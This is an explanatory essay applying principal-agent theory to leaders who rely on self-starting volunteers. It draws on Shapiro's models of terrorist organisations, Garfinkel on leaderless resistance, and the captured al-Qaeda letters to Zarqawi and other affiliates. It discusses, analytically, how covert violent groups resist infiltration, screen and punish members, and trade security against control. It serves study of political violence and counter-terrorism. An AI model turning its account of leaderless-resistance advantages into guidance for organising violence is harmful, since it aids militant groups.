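# How leaders lose control when movements rely on self-starting volunteers

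## What does a leader give up by relying on self-starting volunteers?

Leaders of political movements, armed or peaceful, get other people to act for them in broadly two ways. In directed action, a leader or organisation chooses what will happen and orders someone to do it. In inspired action, people who are moved by a leader's message but have no contact with the leader decide for themselves what to do. These self-starting volunteers act for a cause without orders, pay or membership.

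Britain's counter-terrorism police sort political violence in a similar way. Their public advice site, ProtectUK, calls an attack "directed" when a group overseas trained, funded and supplied the attackers. It calls an attack "enabled" when the group gave some help, usually guidance, but left the final choice of target and method to the attacker. A "self-initiated terrorist" acts out of ideology, with no direction or support from a group overseas. Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. *With a Little Help from my Friends*, a study of how Islamic State used single attackers, argues that a strict split between "networked" and "lone-actor" plots hides many degrees of involvement.

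Inspired action is common. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), lone actors carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years, though some of them may have had help or instructions. Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy in 2016, Sam Mullins found established ties to a foreign terrorist organisation in only seven of 47 jihadist-inspired attacks in Western countries between January 2012 and June 2016.

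### Principals, agents and agency loss

Economists and political scientists study delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal wants something done and relies on an agent to do it, but the agent may want something different.

Suppose a shop owner wants loyal customers and a steady profit for the next twenty years. She hires a manager and pays him a bonus on monthly sales. In December he halves prices to hit his target and has nothing left to sell to the regulars who come in January. Agency loss is the gap, in the owner's eyes, between what the manager did and what she would have chosen. The loss is the same to her whether he cheated her, honestly believed that big sales bring in new customers, or knew something about the street that she didn't. Preference divergence is the disagreement behind the loss, whether it comes from different aims or different information.

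The political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins developed a version of this theory for the US Congress in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991). According to Wikisum's summary, *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, the principal cannot know everything the agent does (hidden action) or knows (hidden information). The principal also faces what they call Madison's dilemma, in which an agent with enough power to do the job has enough power to hurt the principal. In a movement, that power is often just the name, and anyone who acts under it can use up the reputation the leader has built. Kiewiet and McCubbins still think delegation can make both sides much more productive, though much depends on how the principal delegates.

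The Combating Terrorism Center's *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006) applied the theory to al-Qaeda, using documents that US forces had captured. Its theory chapter, written mainly by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, gives three conditions for an agency problem: the principal has to delegate, the principal can neither watch the agent perfectly nor be sure of punishing a transgression, and the two have different preferences. If a leader and followers agreed completely on how best to serve the cause, the leader could delegate everything and lose nothing, even without being able to watch or punish them.

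### Four means of control

The shop owner has four ordinary ways to keep her losses down. She chooses the manager after interviewing him and calling his last employer. She tells him what she wants and answers his questions. She monitors him by counting the stock and reading the accounts. She rewards or punishes him through his pay and, ultimately, his job.

Kiewiet and McCubbins have a slightly different list: screening, contract design, monitoring, and institutional checks, such as a second body that can block the agent. Few movements can put a second body over their followers, but information matters a lot to them. Shapiro's chapter describes a recurring worry in armed groups' writings about how, when everyone is in hiding, to keep members aware of which actions would help the cause and which would backfire.

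Covert organisations do use these means, but at some risk. The Japanese Red Army, a militant left-wing group, screened recruits by making them commit violent crimes. Al-Qaeda asked its people for detailed reports, and in 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, emailed a cell leader in Yemen to complain that he was spending too much and accounting for it badly. Punishment is the hardest to use. When al-Qaeda caught a member named Jamal al-Fadl stealing its money, he fled and offered himself to the US government. Each of these steps also gives opponents more to discover, which is known as the security-control trade-off. Marone's (2014) review of Shapiro's later book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* describes the dilemma as how to keep control of members while staying covert.

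An affiliate is an organised group that has sworn loyalty to another organisation but runs its own operations. Each of a leader's means of control is weaker over affiliates than over employees, and weakest over self-starting volunteers.

| Means of control | Employee | Affiliate | Self-starting volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The principal picks each person | The leader admits or refuses a whole group, but does not pick its members | Volunteers pick themselves |
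| Informing | Instructions and questions, both ways, every day | Letters of advice, often slow, which the group can ignore | Public statements only, with no way to answer a question |
| Watching | Accounts, stock counts, visits | Whatever the group chooses to report, plus the news | The news, after the event |
| Rewarding and punishing | Pay, promotion, dismissal | Granting or withholding the name; a threat to break publicly | Public praise or public disavowal, after the event |

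People who volunteer on their own initiative are not a random sample of a cause's supporters. The cleanest evidence comes from ordinary election campaigns. *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (Enos and Hersh, 2015) surveyed people who were talking to swing voters for Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. These workers were demographically unrepresentative and ideologically extreme, and they cared about atypical issues, even though the campaign was widely considered the best at direct contact with voters.

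Campaigns seem fairly relaxed about volunteers going off-message. *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems* (Chewning, Green and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with campaign operatives and two experiments, found that campaigns worry more about volunteers shirking. It also found that campaigns showed no preference for one ideological type over another in real recruitment. That is probably safe for a campaign that organises its volunteers, because it can brief them and stop using those who cause trouble. A leader who relies on self-starters has roughly the opposite problem, because nobody has a task to shirk and the danger lies in what people do unasked. Open protest groups face this difficulty too. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has remarked that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public server.

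### Why the affiliate column matters

Most of the documentary evidence about leaders losing control concerns affiliates, because their commanders write letters that soldiers sometimes find. Self-starting volunteers, by definition, do not correspond with the leader.

The best-known collection comes from the house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) studied the first 17 documents that the US government released. In them, bin Laden and his circle try everything in the middle column. He publicly accepted an Iraqi group into al-Qaeda in 2004, later declined a pledge of loyalty from al-Shabab in Somalia, and also sent advice. In 2010 he asked an aide to draft a memorandum that would oblige regional groups to consult the centre before acting. Two of his lieutenants threatened the Pakistani Taliban,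 an allied group, with public measures if it did not reform. A member of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group that worked with al-Qaeda, said his side was like "a business affiliate" that could ask al-Qaeda for an opinion but was not under its authority.

Lahoud and colleagues concluded that bin Laden had little control over these groups. They also warned against judging al-Qaeda from so few documents, but Gunpowder & Lead (2012), a blog on terrorism, argued that they had ignored their own warning. Nelly Lahoud, the lead author, later returned to the subject in a book, *The Bin Laden Papers*. According to a review by Schweitzer (2022), part of the book's central argument is that the West failed to grasp how little influence al-Qaeda had over its affiliates. The finding has therefore lasted a decade, though largely through Lahoud's own work.

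Bin Laden could not steer commanders who had his letters, and he seems to have had even weaker means of controlling volunteers he had never met. Every row of the table shows weaker control over volunteers than over affiliates. But agency loss also depends on how far followers' preferences diverge from the leader's, and volunteers' preferences could diverge more or less than affiliates' do. An affiliate has its own funds, local rivals and ambitions to pull it away from the leader. A lone admirer may have none of these, and may know the cause mainly through the leader's own words. Conclusions about volunteers therefore also require evidence about what volunteers want and how they read what leaders publish.

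Groups can also move from one column towards the next without a leader choosing it. In March 2026 the Institute for Economics & Peace warned that a breakdown in communication with Iran had left its allied armed groups acting autonomously and unpredictably.

### What the leader gets in return

Some leaders choose to rely on self-starting volunteers. The American white supremacist Louis Beam popularised the term "leaderless resistance" in an essay he published in 1983 and again in 1992. He argued that government agents could easily infiltrate a pyramid-shaped organisation, and that supporters should instead form small cells reporting to nobody. He thought the cells would know what to do because people who share a philosophy react to events in much the same way. In principal-agent terms, he was betting that preference divergence between leader and cells would be close to zero.

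*Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) is the classic analysis of this trade-off. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security researcher, uses "leaderless resistance" only for causes whose cells have no two-way line of command. He examines animal rights campaigners, the Earth Liberation Front (a label environmental saboteurs used) and individual Islamist attackers. The four benefits that follow come from his account, with a few additions.

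The first benefit of relying on self-starting volunteers is protection from infiltration, which was Beam's own reason for it. Investigators often break a clandestine group by mapping who knows whom and then removing the best-connected people, but this requires links to map. Where cells communicate only through the press and anonymous web pages, an informer has little to give away, and a participant may act only once in a lifetime.

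Deniability is a less certain benefit. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which campaigned against a British animal-testing company, said that it neither organised illegal actions nor knew who was behind them, but it encouraged people to support them. Garfinkel concludes that SHAC was really an organisation that only looked like leaderless resistance, because someone was obtaining confidential documents, running the websites and sending out the times and places of protests. He also doubts that American courts would always accept such denials as a defence. He cites a federal appeals ruling over the "Nuremberg Files", an anti-abortion website, as a sign that an inspirational leader whose words amount to a "true threat" might face a lawsuit or even a conspiracy charge.

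The leader can also move people no recruiter would have met, because the message travels by newspaper and internet. But the leader does not decide which acts the public hears about. According to Garfinkel, the media create a feedback loop in which sympathisers copy the actions that get coverage and forget the rest. Much of the control over the movement's actions therefore passes to news editors, who have no interest in its strategy.

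Finally, a movement of self-starting volunteers can survive arrests. Garfinkel imagines the Earth Liberation Front going for years without a single member until somebody finds the old writings and acts in its name. Al-Qaeda took a partial step in this direction after 2001, when it lost its base in Afghanistan and several senior planners. The Combating Terrorism Center relays a report that al-Qaeda's council met in November 2002 and decided that the group could no longer exist as a hierarchy. Necessity may be only part of the reason, since the center's later study *Cracks in the Foundation* argues that al-Qaeda had always prioritized inspiring a wider movement over building its own capacity.

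A leader who relies on self-starting volunteers also gives up some competence. In Mullins's data, attacks with established links to a foreign group killed 26.4 people on average, while the others killed about one. This comparison leaves out the June 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, whose links were then unclear; counting it as unlinked would raise the lower figure to 2.4. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone actors are three times as likely as groups to carry an attack through. Both findings can be true because people who act alone are harder to stop beforehand but, on average, do less harm once they start.

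### Why such movements rarely moderate

Garfinkel calls adopting the strategy "an admission of failure", a last resort for causes that lack broad support and fear informers. Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, likewise finds that its users are mostly the weaker side in a conflict.

Garfinkel also argues that movements of this kind are unlikely to grow milder with time. An ordinary organisation acquires assets, salaried staff and relationships that violence puts at risk, so its members have a reason to protect them. A leaderless movement has none of these. Members who become more moderate leave, but the movement's writings and the news reports of its past actions continue to attract recruits. The movement has no "off" switch, as Garfinkel puts it, and nobody with whom its opponents could negotiate.

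Garfinkel's argument rests on a proposed mechanism and three case studies. He does not follow a large set of movements over time to see how many calmed down. He also concedes that leaderless resistance is unstable, because success breeds fan clubs and support groups, which grow into networks that the police can map. Still, the mechanism is plausible. It implies that a leader who moderates is in the same position as any other member who does, and the leader's old speeches keep circulating.

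For a leader who wants something specific from politics, agency loss takes three main forms. The first is unwanted targets. During SHAC's campaign against an insurer of the testing company, activists in Boston allegedly stalked a mid-level manager who apparently had nothing to do with the account. The second is bad timing. Volunteers may act in the middle of a negotiation, or carry on after the leader has got what he wanted, because the strategy includes no way to stop them. The third is backlash, meaning the loss of support, or the new repression or law, that follows an act done in the movement's name. Of the tools in the bottom row of the table, the leader keeps only disavowal against all three, and can use it only after the act, by stating publicly that the act was wrong and was not the movement's.

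## Why do followers who share the cause still choose actions the leader would not?

Two people with identical aims can disagree about what to do next. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) distinguishes underlying preferences, which are what someone ultimately wants, from induced preferences, which are what that person wants to do next and also depend on what they have heard and what they think it implies. Louis Beam expected scattered cells to act alike because they shared a philosophy, but this distinction is the first of several reasons Shapiro gives to think they won't.

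The Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah had disputes of both sorts. In early 2004 Noordin Top, who led a breakaway faction, asked a mid-level commander for people and money to fight America and its allies anywhere. The commander refused because, he said, he understood jihad differently, so their dispute was about aims. In 1999 the group's leader ordered a regional command to send fighters to Ambon, in eastern Indonesia, where Christians and Muslims were fighting. Members of the command resisted for months because they thought the conflict was a political quarrel between locals and migrants. According to Shapiro, they had the same information as their leader but drew a different conclusion.

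### Recruits, information and isolation

Shapiro attributes the disagreement in covert groups to whom they recruit, what information reaches those recruits, and how living in hiding affects their judgement.

People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than their leaders do. Lenin complained that men recruited for their military ability pushed for operations even when they served no political purpose. The Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, had similar trouble with its specialist combat units. Jemaah Islamiyah filled out its paramilitary units with career criminals and had problems with both excessive violence and ordinary crime.

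Leaders and operatives also have different information. In Shapiro's account, the leader knows more about which actions will help politically, and delegates only because somebody else has to carry them out. Most theories of delegation assume instead that the person given the task knows more, as a shop manager knows the neighborhood better than the owner does. He thinks the leader's advantage is common elsewhere too, for instance in armies, where senior officers have risen through the ranks. During the Islamist revolt in Syria between 1979 and 1982, local cells repeatedly mounted attacks that the leadership abroad opposed because of what it knew about the wider political situation.

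Distant leaders are sometimes less cautious than people on the ground. Hamas's leaders in Amman, for example, authorised attacks when its political leaders in Gaza wanted to lie low. A leader in deep hiding also gets news late and may know less than a follower with a television. Shapiro's assumption is reasonable for most of his cases, but it needs checking in each new one.

Isolation affects followers' choices more slowly. Members of an underground cell see few outsiders, depend heavily on one another and run a risk with every contact. They can come to value action for its own sake and to think the same news justifies more violence than outsiders do. Shapiro finds this pattern among Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries, communist insurgents in Malaya and Italy's Red Brigades. These were all organised groups, so they are only indirect evidence about people who act alone, who may be isolated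 but have no comrades.

For *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) collected every suitable memoir by a participant that they could find in English, French or Spanish. Of the 90 memoirs, 57 described significant agency problems. These included disputes over money and logistics as well as goals, tactics and targets, so not all 57 writers necessarily saw colleagues attack the wrong target. Only eight of the memoirs came from jihadist groups. The memoirs may also underreport disputes, because most of the writers remembered their time fondly and had some reason to leave quarrels out.

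### When is a message worth the risk?

Shapiro's simplest model has one leader, one follower and one action. The possible actions lie on a line that, for illustration, runs from bold to cautious. The leader thinks one point on the line, θ, would serve the cause best, and only the leader knows where it is. The follower prefers θ − d, which is d steps bolder, so d measures preference divergence. The leader can send a message about θ or stay silent, and then the follower chooses an action.

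A message helps the follower find θ, but it also gives opponents something to discover. The action succeeds with probability l if the leader stays silent and with a lower probability, h, if the leader communicates. This is the security-control trade-off. The Basque separatist group ETA experienced the security risk in November 1986, when French police seized a large cache of its documents at a chair factory and used them to plan damaging raids. Shapiro and Siegel point out that when French police caught one of ETA's top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

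Suppose for now that the follower will do as the leader asks. Shapiro shows that the leader should then speak only if

|θ − E(θ)| > f(l − h) / (βl)

Here E(θ) is the follower's best guess without a message, f is how much a failed action harms the leader, and β is how much harm a wrong choice does. The leader stays silent when the follower's guess is close enough. When the situation is unusual, the leader sends a message and accepts the added risk that the action will fail. Leaders should therefore communicate more when a wrong choice would do more harm, and less when a failed action would.

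Shapiro tested the prediction about mistakes on 109 documents that coalition forces captured near Sinjar, Iraq, in October 2007. The documents came from the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had been losing local support since the summer of 2006 and so had more to lose from careless violence. Its paperwork grew, as the theory predicts. Shapiro and Siegel compare a report from late 2006, which covers about two months and groups spending into broad categories, with one from early 2007, which covers 15 days and lists every payment with its recipient and purpose. They warn that the captured papers are not a random sample. The group had also declared itself a state in October 2006, which gave it another reason to keep better records.

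### A worked example

Suppose campaigners against a new road are planning a protest while their leader is in private talks with the council. How cautious the protest should be depends on the talks, which the followers know nothing about.

The numbers here are illustrative. A successful protest is worth 10 minus the squared distance between what happens and the leader's ideal, and a failed protest is worth nothing. If the leader stays silent, the followers' uncertainty about the ideal reduces the value of a successful protest by 4 on average. They also want to be one step bolder than the leader, and this bias reduces the value by another 1 (one squared). A private message removes the uncertainty but not the bias, because followers who know exactly what the leader wants may still want something else.

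| Illustrative case | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, followers one step bolder | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Message that carries some risk | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Message that carries a high risk | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Silence, followers three steps bolder | 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

If followers are one step bolder than the leader, the message is worth sending as long as the chance of success stays above about 0.44. If they are three steps bolder, the bias lowers the leader's payoff by 9, and the leader is better off with no protest. Greater competence among these followers would then leave the leader worse off. If their chance of success rose to 0.9, the leader's expected value would fall to −2.7.

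A leader who expects a payoff of −2.4 from delegating can refuse to delegate and get zero instead. But a self-starting volunteer goes ahead with the protest without being asked, and the leader bears the loss. Shapiro's models assume that the leader has hired the follower, so they leave out this part of the problem, which is probably the worst part for a leader who relies on volunteers.

### Why followers stop believing messages

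The table applies when the leader's message is honest and followers believe it. In Shapiro's one-round model, these conditions can't both fully hold if the leader and followers disagree at all.

If the leader's ideal is six on the scale of caution and the followers want to be one step bolder, they will choose five when the leader honestly says "six". The leader would do better to say "seven". But followers who expect this will subtract another step, so the leader has to exaggerate further, and soon followers can't tell from the number what the leader wants.

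Shapiro takes the solution from a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The leader can credibly name a range, such as "fairly cautious" or "fairly bold", but not an exact point. The closer the two sides are, the more ranges the leader can distinguish and the narrower each can be, until the message becomes exact as d approaches zero. As d grows, the ranges widen and the leader can tell followers little that they should believe.

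Leaders most need to correct the followers who disagree with them most, but those followers have the best reason to suspect that the leader is exaggerating. In the example, when the chance of success is 0.6, a fully believed message to followers who are three steps bolder would raise the leader's expected value from −2.4 to 0.6.

### What punishment adds

Shapiro then has the leader and follower interact twice. The leader doesn't know how far the follower disagrees, but can watch the first action and punish or replace the follower before the second. A follower who wants to keep his place may hide his disagreement and do as he is told the first time. The leader can then give honest instructions, because the follower will carry them out.

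Two conditions have to hold. The punishment must hurt the follower enough to matter, and the leader must gain enough from punishing to go through with it. A simpler version appears in Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, a technical companion to his book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*. There the follower obeys if

r ≥ (1 − δ)t

In this inequality, t is what the follower gains from doing things his own way, r is how much the punishment hurts, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the second action. If he disobeys now, he gets t − r and loses his place. If he obeys, he keeps his place and can do as he likes next time, which is worth δt today.

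Shapiro concludes that leaders do best when they can punish followers, but not too easily. If a leader would replace followers whatever they did, the followers would gain nothing by obeying.

In practice, leaders usually find it hard to punish members who disobey. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that an admiral doesn't have to worry about being shot by an off-duty sailor, but his own commander had to worry about being shot by his men. A punished member can also go to the police. *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2007) cites a study of Palestinian groups in Lebanon between 1976 and 1983, which found that groups that punished disloyalty had to pay their members more.

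Replacements are also scarce. Shapiro and Siegel argue in their later article that few people are willing to join a terrorist group, even among those who believe deeply in its cause, and that each new recruit is a security risk. Leaders therefore keep people they would rather replace. In the article's formal model, a leader can even benefit from occasionally using an agent he knows to be worse, because the better agent works harder if he might be passed over.

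The inequality looks much harder to satisfy for self-starting volunteers. The leader never gave them a place, so they can't lose it by disobeying. They can act as they please both now and later, so δ drops out, and a volunteer holds back only if r is at least as large as t. The leader usually can't reach the volunteer, so r is close to zero. The main exception is a volunteer who cares what the leader thinks. Public disavowal might hurt that volunteer, but it can only deter them if they expect it beforehand.

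### Who answers a broadcast?

An armed group at least chooses whom to send. A broadcast reaches everybody, and the people who act on it choose themselves.

In another illustrative case, a leader has a million listeners whose views follow a bell curve centered on the leader's own, with a standard deviation of one step on the scale of caution. About 1,350 of them will want something at least three steps bolder than the leader does, which is the disagreement in the last row of the table. Another 1,350 will be at least three steps more cautious, but they will stay at home. If the boldest listeners are the most likely to act, the average supporter's agreement with the leader is almost irrelevant. Larger audiences make this worse because they contain more people whose views are this far from the leader's.

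Studies of political parties give this picture some support. Using national survey data, Hershey and Birkhead (2018) found in *Assessing the Ideological Extremism of American Party Activists* that activists tend to be more extreme than inactive party supporters. But in *Why it’s unfair to tar all party activists with the same brush*, Birkhead and Hershey stress that some kinds of activism are clearly associated with extremism and others much less so.

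The Obama volunteers surveyed by Enos and Hersh had unusual views and also misunderstood what mattered to the voters they were talking to. Enos and Hersh found little evidence that the campaign corrected for this.

Canvassers are very different from people who answer a militant's call, but an argument in Shapiro's chapter on terrorist finance may link the two. He argues that the middlemen who handle money tend to be less committed than the fighters because their work is safer. By the same logic, a call to do something dangerous should attract the most committed listeners. But commitment isn't the same as extremism, and a very committed follower might be unusually willing to hold back if asked.

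Self-selection causes trouble even if nobody is extreme. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want the common good and could each take some action alone. Each estimates its value, with honest errors that are as likely to be too low as too high, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

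1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, an action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1, so each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. Because the most optimistic person can act alone, the chance of a mistaken action rises to about 50% with four people. The same formula gives about 97% for 20 people.

A very careful volunteer could allow for this without contacting anyone by asking, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, what the action would be worth if everyone else in a position to take it had judged it a bad idea. But the volunteer would need some idea of how many others there are. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform. People who act alone are sometimes right, though that may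 reassure others more than it reassures the leader.

### Can shared ideology replace supervision?

Beam's defenders could reply that this applies only to loosely committed followers, and that people who share a strong enough ideology don't need watching. The best evidence for their view comes from rebel armies.

Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* compares four insurgent movements in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, using interviews with nearly 200 combatants and civilians. It distinguishes "activist" rebellions, which begin with few resources and attract committed believers, from "opportunistic" ones, which attract people looking for quick material gain. In the chapter "Violence", Weinstein (2006) argues that activist rebellions harm civilians less and choose their targets more carefully. But the believers in his cases were also supervised, and he attributes their restraint to the institutions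 that activist rebellions tend to have. He argues that most indiscriminate violence comes from groups that cannot police their own ranks.

A survey of 1,043 former fighters from Sierra Leone's civil war helps separate the effects of ideology and discipline. In *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) found more abuse in units that had attracted recruits with promises of money or diamonds, which fits the idea that shared aims restrain people. But a unit's internal discipline was a much stronger predictor of abuse. Ties of friendship, family and home community within a unit made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

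The discipline result probably looks stronger than it is. Humphreys and Weinstein measured discipline by asking whether a unit would punish offences such as stealing from a comrade, and measured abuse partly by asking whether it would punish offences against civilians. Fighters from a generally strict unit would say yes to both, so some of the correlation comes from the similarity of the questions. Humphreys and Weinstein also note that good discipline increases abuse if the leaders want abuse.

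The political scientist Amelia Hoover Green makes the strongest case for ideology. *The commander's dilemma* (Hoover Green 2016) describes commanders who need fighters willing to use violence without hesitation but must also keep some control over how much they use, of what kind and against whom. *Learning Restraint* (Hoover Green 2013), an earlier paper on El Salvador's civil war, argues that rewards and punishments are not enough to keep that control. It works best when commanders bring fighters' preferences into line with their own, which in Shapiro's terms means shrinking d. The main tool is political education. Hoover Green expected groups with strong and consistent political education to use fewer kinds of violence, and found what she calls preliminary support in cross-national data on reported rape by rebels and in the Salvadoran case.

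In Drexel University's interview *The Commander's Dilemma* (2019), Hoover Green says that political education has to be a detailed set of ideas about what the fighters are fighting for, not something vague like "yay democracy". Teaching those ideas consistently and noticing who has misunderstood them takes an organisation, which a leader of self-starting volunteers has given up. Humanitarian agencies have met a similar limit. The Political Violence at a Glance post *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* (2018) reports that training in the laws of war can be effective in centralised forces, but that agencies have had to look for other ways to encourage restraint where central control is missing.

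Even perfect agreement would solve only part of the problem. If the followers' bias in the road example were zero, so that they wanted exactly what the leader wants, silence would be worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to the leader. Followers who also knew the leader's ideal would deliver 0.8 × 10 = 8.0. The difference of 3.2 arises because the campaigners don't know about the talks with the council, and the leader can't tell them in public without putting the talks at risk.

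## What did al-Qaeda's leaders object to in their affiliates' attacks?

The earliest detailed complaints in these letters concern Iraq, where the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi led al-Qaeda's affiliate. Al-Qaeda is a Sunni organisation, and most Iraqis are Shia. *The Islamic State Planned For Sectarian War in Iraq From the Beginning* (Orton, 2017) describes a 17-page memo in which Zarqawi told bin Laden how he would defeat the Americans by starting a total war between the two sects. The courier was still carrying a digital copy when he was captured, and US officials published a translation in February 2004. When bin Laden accepted Zarqawi's group into al-Qaeda that December, he had plenty of warning of this plan.

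### Zawahiri's advice to Zarqawi

Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Zarqawi on 9 July 2005. According to the *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, he wanted Zarqawi to drive the Americans out and build an Islamic authority in Iraq before extending the war to neighbouring countries and Israel. All of this depended on popular support, which Zawahiri thought the movement might need soon because the Americans could leave early. He pointed to the Taliban, who had limited government to religious students and people from Kandahar. Other Afghans felt little attachment to the regime and did not defend it when the Americans invaded.

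He therefore advised Zarqawi to consult more factions, stay united with other fighters, avoid public quarrels with religious scholars, stop attacking the Shia and cut back on excessive violence. He did not object to killing Shia in principle, since he thought a clash with them was inevitable and that Zarqawi had good grounds for it. But he worried that most Muslims did not understand those grounds and that Iran might step in to protect Iraq's Shia.

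He objected to beheading hostages for similar reasons, warning that such slaughter put off ordinary Muslims and that more than half the battle was taking place in the media, according to The Christian Science Monitor article *In Al Qaeda letter, a strategic blueprint*.

Zawahiri was not well placed to give Zarqawi orders. In *Is al-Zawahiri's Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?*, the Jamestown Foundation notes that he also asked Zarqawi for money, because al-Qaeda's own funding had suffered badly. He could hardly threaten to cut Zarqawi's funding when he needed money from him.

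Some people doubted that Zawahiri had written the letter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released it on 11 October 2005 as *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* and expressed the "highest confidence" in its authenticity, but al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch called it a fake within days. Cole (2005) also doubted its authenticity in *Zawahiri Letter to Zarqawi*, partly because of a blessing in the Arabic text, though he added that many readers had written to correct him on that point.

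The best evidence that the first letter was genuine is a second letter, which US and Iraqi forces found in June 2006 at the safe house where an air strike had killed Zarqawi. In it, a senior al-Qaeda figure known as Atiyya told Zarqawi that the first letter was real. Both letters were released by governments at war with al-Qaeda, so a sceptic could doubt both. But the letters from bin Laden's house contain many of the same complaints.

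According to the US military news story *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (Garamone, 2005), the Americans intercepted Zawahiri's letter before it reached Zarqawi. If so, Zarqawi could not have read his superior's advice until the Americans published it. Atiyya told him to study the version they had released.

In November 2005, the month after that release, Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman, Jordan. *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006), from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes the bombings as the culmination of a widening campaign that had alienated fellow Sunnis and reduced support for al-Qaeda.

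### Atiyya's orders

Atiyya, a Libyan who had joined the Islamist rebels in Algeria in the 1990s, wrote to Zarqawi in December 2005 while visiting al-Qaeda's leaders, probably in Pakistan. He had watched the Algerian rebels come close to taking power in 1994 and 1995 and then lose public support through harshness and arrogance. He thought they had destroyed themselves, and he feared that Zarqawi would do the same.

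Atiyya told Zarqawi to consult bin Laden and Zawahiri before any decision with broad consequences, such as declaring war on the Shia, extending the war to neighbouring countries or mounting very large operations. He also told him to spare any respected Sunni scholar or tribal leader, and to work with other Iraqi groups whether or not they joined al-Qaeda. Atiyya would have accepted half as many attacks a day, or even fewer, because he thought a long war favoured the movement. He wrote that sending messengers to the leadership mattered more than another operation like the one in Amman.

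Some of this reads like an order, and in translation Atiyya uses the word "command". But he also admitted that the leaders were weak, that Zarqawi could send messengers more easily than they could, and that their picture of Iraq might be wrong. The leaders had so little power over Zarqawi that Atiyya could only suggest he hand over to somebody more suitable, and left him to judge whether that was possible.

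Zarqawi died at most six months after receiving the letter. According to Lahoud and colleagues, he turned against Iraqi Sunni militants who disapproved of his tactics, and the indiscriminate attacks continued under his successors. In March 2007 an anonymous correspondent, apparently an Egyptian, wrote that the new leaders were extremists and that he had already rebuked them. US forces found another batch of letters in April 2008. FDD's Long War Journal (2008) published a translation and reported divisions, leadership failures and communication problems.

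### Bin Laden's complaints, 2010 to 2011

West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published the 17 Abbottabad documents, which total 175 pages in Arabic, in May 2012. They date from September 2006 to April 2011, a week before bin Laden's death. The leaders' complaints in the later letters covered Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia as well as Iraq.

In the second half of 2010 bin Laden wrote Atiyya a 44-page letter about the growing number of "mistakes" by fighters in many regions. He was especially worried about their use of *tatarrus*, a concept in Islamic law that allows a commander, in special circumstances, to attack an enemy even if non-combatants, including Muslims, may die. Lahoud and colleagues compare it to the modern idea of collateral damage. Bin Laden thought that regional groups had turned a rare exception into the norm, and that the resulting Muslim deaths were losing the movement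 a great deal of sympathy.

The memorandum bin Laden asked Atiyya to draft would have required every regional leader to discipline his fighters, and to explain and apologise when non-combatants died, even if the dead were sinners. If a leader failed to apologise, al-Qaeda's central leadership would do so on his behalf. Bin Laden also planned a public statement announcing a new phase in which the movement would correct its mistakes and win back people who had lost trust in it. He doesn't seem to have issued the statement before he died, and Zawahiri didn't publish general guidelines for fighters until 2013.

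In Yemen the dispute was about strategy. Nasir al-Wuhayshi, who led the affiliate there, believed the time had come to take the capital. Bin Laden thought an Islamic state declared too early would fail, because Saudi Arabia would pay Yemeni tribes to fight it and the United States could still bring down any state al-Qaeda set up. He wanted the affiliate to stop fighting Yemen's army and police and concentrate on Americans.

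*Letter Regarding Al Qaida Strategy*, a set of draft paragraphs released by the Combating Terrorism Center, makes this argument most clearly. It compares America to the trunk of a wicked tree, and NATO countries and Arab governments to its branches. A man with a saw and limited strength, it argues, should keep cutting the trunk even when he could cut off a branch such as Britain. Either bin Laden or Atiyya used the same image in a letter to Wuhayshi. Wuhayshi's group went on attacking the Yemeni army and police, so he either rejected the advice or never received it.

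Bin Laden had helped create this problem. In December 2004 he publicly told Saudis to depose their ruler, by force if necessary. A correspondent in Riyadh sharply rebuked him in September 2006, writing that Saudi Arabia was the rear base for jihadist activity around the world, that violence there had made people recoil from the word "jihad", and that a leader so far from events was bound to misjudge them. In March 2009 bin Laden was still telling Muslims to fight and overthrow their governments.

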